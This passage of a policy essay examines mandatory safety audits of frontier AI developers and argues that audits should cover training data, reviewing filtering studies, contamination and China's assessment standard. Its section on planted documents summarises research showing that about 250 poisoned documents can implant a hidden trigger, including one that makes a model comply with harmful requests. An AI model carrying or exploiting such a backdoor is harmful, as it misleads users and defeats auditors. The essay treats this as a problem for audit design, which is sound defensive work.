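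Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They think the two higher levels need more research. The FRONTIER Act would give verification organisations access to unredacted records at any time, which is probably enough for level 2. But the Act does not by itself provide the tools to detect determined deception, and a law requiring level 4 now would require audits that nobody knows how to do.

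### Too few auditors

Khan says a pool of outside auditors qualified to audit frontier developers "does not meaningfully exist today", and most people with the right experience work for the companies that need auditing. The FRONTIER Act would give officials only 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers.

But there are few companies to audit. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so even an audit of each every six months would mean about ten a year. She points out that governments usually license private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves. Here, government employees could do the work, with better access to classified information and without taking a fee from the developer. This is a good alternative if the government can pay enough to recruit them. CAISI's recent troubles suggest that this approach would also need more stable leadership.

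### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Rif Saurous of METR told California's Senate that evaluators were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they wanted to keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Financial auditing shows how serious auditors' conflicts of interest can become. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress then limited the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In its 2023 inspections, the board still found that 46% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, though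 it picks many of these audits because they look risky.

An experiment in India suggests a better remedy. Industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reported that these auditors often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Auditors under this new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and their plants reduced their pollution.

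California's report recommends that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which is close to what worked in Gujarat. Rechecking auditors' work would be harder for AI, because judging whether a model might deceive its developer is much harder than measuring smoke. Still, the Gujarat experiment is a strong reason not to let each developer pick its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but developers would still hire them.

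### Leaks and delays

An auditor with deep access could leak a company's secrets or give hackers another way in. Keeping sensitive material on the developer's computers can reduce this risk, and auditors usually don't need to take a copy of a model's weights. Audit reports are harder to protect. Under the House proposals, any state attorney general could request confidential reports, so dozens of offices might hold descriptions of weaknesses in the most powerful models. Lawmakers could restrict the most dangerous details to a secure federal site and still share the main findings with the states.

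Companies also worry about delay. Yearly and six-monthly audits would not delay a release, because developers do not have to finish one before launch, but testing before each release could be slow. OpenAI released at least six models between February and November 2026, and a separate 30-day review of each would have taken 180 days in total. To reduce delays, testers could start during training, and OpenAI suggests exempting updates that change little. Someone would have to decide which updates qualify, preferably not the developer alone.

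A delay also harms people who would have benefited from the model. A bank might wait longer for a tool that finds security flaws in its software while criminals use a different tool. This is a good reason to limit compulsory testing to the most capable models and set a deadline for the tests, but it does not justify automatic release when testers run out of time.

### When a check gives false comfort

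People may trust a model more because somebody has audited it, but the auditor may be wrong. EY audited the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade before it collapsed in 2020, when €1.9 billion supposedly in its accounts turned out to be missing.

Government approval can fail too. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after letting Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Boeing had given a piece of flight-control software more power to push the plane's nose down, and some officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the regulator then grounded the plane for 20 months.

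Khan sees a similar danger in OpenAI's proposal, because CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it was testing. If developers supplied most of the methods and measurements, CAISI's name could make an industry standard look independent. Some cooperation is unavoidable, so she wants the methods to be public and CAISI to have the final say.

Aviation still suggests that the power to stop a product is worth having. Regulators could keep the 737 MAX grounded while Boeing changed its software. An auditor who found the same fault but could only publish a report would have had to rely on airlines to read it. Reports about AI models should also state what the auditor could not check, since a vague assurance might be worse than none.

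### Models that anyone can download

Emergency powers depend on someone being able to switch the model off. If a developer has released the weights, people can copy them to their own computers, and an order to the developer will not remove those copies. Khan notes that a developer in this position also cannot see how people use its model, so it may never learn about incidents it is supposed to report.

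This makes checks before release more important for open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this by treating the release of weights as a possible "substantial modification", which would require a new risk assessment. But the developer would do that assessment itself and would not need government permission to continue. Independent researchers also learn a lot from open models, so a ban on releasing weights would hinder their work.

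Mandatory audits would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. American law can bind a Chinese company that does business in the United States, and officials could stop it from selling to American customers, but they could do much less about weights it had posted on a foreign website. Opponents conclude that strict audits would slow American companies but not foreign ones. The worry is reasonable, but American models can also do harm, as Hugging Face discovered. An international agreement would do more to address competition between countries than weaker testing at home.

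### After the November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They also say House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. Many Democrats want to investigate AI companies and pass safety rules, but some future committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee that might take over part of their work.

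These majorities are too small to pass a law without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 31 Republican votes in a full House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override. Trump said in September that existing powers were enough to regulate AI companies, which suggests he would not sign a strict bill.

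The bills also expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. If the Act has not passed by the time Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The dispute over state laws may be harder to settle than the audits. Trahan's redraft protects stricter state laws, while Obernolte originally wanted a single national standard. If she drops too much of what he wants, she may lose the Republican votes she needs.

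California has a clearer path. Its legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". His statement does not mention compulsory audits, which may be harder to pass and will take longer to set up. A New York State Senate bill would provide for outside verification that developers follow their frameworks, a weaker check than California's plan because developers would still write the standard. Either state could act before Congress does, but a later federal law could override the state's law unless Congress adopted something like Trahan's redraft.

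## Should a safety audit examine the training data?

Most proposals for mandatory audits focus on the model and the developer's procedures, and leave the training data to copyright and privacy law. But the data affects how dangerous a model is and how much its test results can be trusted. Experiments since 2025 support this, though they used models much smaller than frontier models.

### Leaving dangerous text out

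O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing certain biology texts from the training data would keep a model ignorant of what they contained. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Some models got all the text and others got a filtered version. The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 91% of the collection.
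2. A classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

For the main training run, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search flagged, about 8% of the total. They used the classifier only in a later stage of training, for one version of the filter. It takes less than 1% of the computing that training does.

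The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of a test of hazardous biology knowledge, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can undo most safeguards that developers add after training. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain.

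The retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could do much more of it. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power. The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a chatbot with web search could find the missing information online. An additional safeguard prevented the models from using such passages, but no defence the researchers tested withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. The test covers knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one. The filter's word list came from documents assembled for the same research project as the test, so the results may overstate how well the filter would work on unfamiliar material.

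Later work suggests that developers could go further. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring a billion-weight model back to the level of an unfiltered one as they did after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford in which filtering weakened hazardous knowledge more in larger models than in smaller ones. This trend is encouraging, but the largest model in their study had only 1.8 billion weights.

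Filtering also removes useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that drops whole documents loses good material as well. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that a model has to see hazardous text to learn exactly what it should refuse. Its method keeps the text and puts a marker before each hazardous sentence. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that such exposure helps with general behaviour, such as avoiding abusive language, but that filtering works better for precise facts found in few documents. Marking may suit a model that stays on the developer's computers, but it seems riskier for a downloadable model because someone could still extract the knowledge.

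Most frontier developers already do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers that mentioned filtering explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked. An auditor with access to the filter and a sample of the rejected documents could find out.

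### Planted documents

An attacker can also poison training data by adding text to the web in the hope that a crawler will collect it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much planted text an attacker would need. The researchers trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and tried to teach them to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

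In models of every size, 250 planted documents were enough to poison the model, but 100 were not. For the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

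Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, but in a separate experiment Souly and colleagues used planted examples in post-training to make a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret phrase. Again, the number of examples mattered more than their share of the data. Nobody has shown that the same number would work on a frontier model, which has far more weights and goes through much more post-training. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened one of the hidden behaviours.

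A poisoned model behaves normally until the phrase appears in its input, so an auditor who only tests the model will probably miss the problem. Reading a random sample of the data would not help much either. If the largest model's training text came to 260 million documents, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned ones. An auditor would do better to check where the data came from, who could have altered it before training, and how the developer looks for suspicious patterns.

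### Leaked test questions

Training data can also spoil a test by accident, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems on a 100-question test without having seen them, but the developer's crawler copied a web page with 30 of the questions and their answers. If the model has memorised those 30, it will get them all right, along with about 42 of the other 70. It will score 72 instead of 60, and the developer may mistake the difference for progress.

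Test questions that leak into the training data can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. A leaked test of weapons knowledge makes the model look more dangerous, because it can recite answers it could not work out. The model could look safer if the leaked test checks whether it refuses dangerous requests. Leaks may also help a model recognise that it is being tested, which can make it behave more or less safely than it otherwise would.

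An auditor with the training data can search it for the test questions and recalculate the score without the leaked ones, though the search will miss some paraphrases and translations. Testers without the data can write new questions of similar difficulty and compare the scores. When researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for a popular test of school mathematics, some models did markedly worse on the new questions, but most of the leading models did not. Writing new questions is expensive, especially in subjects with few experts, and the new questions can leak too.

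### Five ways to control data

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes controlling data to stop models from acquiring dangerous capabilities. It mostly leaves out copyright and privacy, which other researchers had already covered at length, and recommends five measures. Governments and developers have since adopted parts of some of these measures.

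| Measure | How it would work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Publishers put a random code in a hazardous document and register it with a regulator; developers exclude any document that contains it | Not required by the EU or US state frontier laws; some test authors put similar codes in their files |
| Compulsory filtering | A government agency sets the criteria and auditors check the filters | China requires filtering of unlawful content; elsewhere mostly voluntary |
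| Dataset reporting | Large developers and data vendors disclose their datasets to a government auditor | The EU requires summaries and documentation, but not the datasets themselves |
| Dataset security | Developers protect training data as carefully as model weights | EU and state laws concentrate on protecting models |
| Identity checks | Data vendors verify who is buying large or sensitive datasets | Not required by the EU or US state frontier laws |

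The EU's safety code gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a suitable safeguard, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice Key Takeaways*. A company can choose other safeguards instead.

Hausenloy and colleagues would start with canary tokens because they are cheap, then add reporting and identity checks, and make filtering and security compulsory only if necessary. Canary tokens work only if publishers cooperate and nobody deletes the tokens when copying the text. The list of tokens would also need protection, since anyone who stole it could find hazardous documents with it. Reporting seems more useful to an auditor because it covers documents that nobody thought to mark.

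All five measures are harder to apply to synthetic data. A developer can use an unreleased model that has no safeguards to write training text, which never passes through a website or a vendor. An auditor would have to ask which models wrote the text and what instructions they received.

### China's combined check

China comes closest to checking training data and models together before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

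The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the tests. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration process. The main steps are:

1. Before collecting data from a website or other source, the provider checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not use the source. It checks again after collection.
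2. It filters all the data with keywords, classifiers or human checks.
3. For each type of data, such as text or images, assessors check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also use software to check at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that must be acceptable.
4. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model for a manual check and at least 1,000 for an automated one. In each, at least 90% of the answers must be free of the 31 risks that the standard lists. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the ones it should answer.

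The standard also bars providers from collecting pages that robots.txt closes to crawlers, infringing intellectual property, or using personal information without consent or another legal ground. On paper, these rules give the newspaper and the woman who described her illness on a forum more protection than they have in the United States.

Some of these rules may be too strict to enforce. For example, assessors must find no unlawfully used personal information in a random sample of 4,000 items. If one item in 1,000 broke the rule, the dataset would have about a 2% chance of passing. CSET, which translated the standard, questions how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

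The provider also supplies much of the evidence. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) reports that a central part of China's algorithm filings is a self-assessment on an official template, and that the public sees little more than names, categories and purposes. Several companies covered by the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

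It also defines safety differently from the EU and US frontier laws. The 31 risks include subverting state power, harming the national image, discrimination, pornography, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. They don't include a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. The data checks might therefore reject an essay criticising the Communist Party but pass a virology paper that gave a model dangerous knowledge.

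The thresholds would be a poor fit for those dangers anyway. A dataset of a billion documents could pass with 4% of them unacceptable, which is 40 million documents. That may be tolerable for rude comments, but dangerous knowledge can come from a small number of papers, and 250 documents were enough to poison the models in the British study.

### What an auditor could see in Europe and Illinois

Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including how they obtained and selected their data, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains how to prepare this documentation. The AI Office can request it and further information, so it can learn much more than readers of the public summary. But a description of a filter doesn't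 show the filter's results, and no rule requires providers to hand over their datasets routinely. An outside evaluator hired under the safety code mainly tests the model, and would probably see only the data needed for those tests.

The Illinois audit covers compliance with the state's framework requirements, according to Wilson Sonsini, so how much of the data an auditor can see depends on what the developer promises in its framework. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, writes that it removes text about making dangerous pathogens. The auditor could reasonably ask for the filter, its error rates and samples of what it kept and removed. If the framework does not mention training data, Larkspur can argue that the auditor has no need to see any. A developer that promises more may therefore face a deeper audit.

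An auditor who receives a dataset still has to verify that the developer trained the model on it. A company could hand over a clean copy that omits data added later. Hausenloy and colleagues describe methods for proving which data produced a model, but call them "emerging". For now, an auditor would have to compare the dataset with training logs and question the engineers.

### One audit or two?

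A joint audit would save work. Once an auditor has secure access to a dataset and a record of its sources, checking it for pirated books takes much less effort than a separate audit would. The same search tools could find leaked test questions, hazardous papers and a novelist's work. Some material, such as images of child abuse, belongs in both kinds of audit, and an auditor shouldn't ignore it even if the assignment is about weapons.

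But a safety auditor cannot settle whether training on a novel is fair use when American judges disagree about it. If release depended on the answer, a copyright dispute could delay a model that posed no unusual danger, and a publisher could use the threat of delay to demand a higher fee. The EU's code already separates copyright from safety. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all providers, while its safety chapter covers only the few whose models pose systemic risk.

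Developers would also resist the audit more. If a safety report might become evidence in a copyright lawsuit worth billions, their lawyers would try to limit what the auditor could see and write down. The auditor might then learn less about dangerous data. A safety review with many purposes may also neglect the most severe harms, a risk that China's standard illustrates.

A safety audit should therefore include the training data but leave ownership disputes to the courts. The auditor would examine how the developer filtered and secured the data, whether the data is contaminated or poisoned, and whether the developer keeps searchable records of its sources. Copyright owners could seek those records through a separate procedure, such as the subpoena in the TRAIN Act, and privacy regulators could demand them under their own powers.

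Legislators would have to decide what happens when a safety auditor finds a library of pirated works. Requiring the auditor to tell every possible claimant would encourage developers to hide their data, but requiring complete secrecy would make the auditor help conceal a wrong. One compromise is to keep the finding out of the published safety report but forbid the developer to destroy the records, so that a court can still order the developer to produce them.
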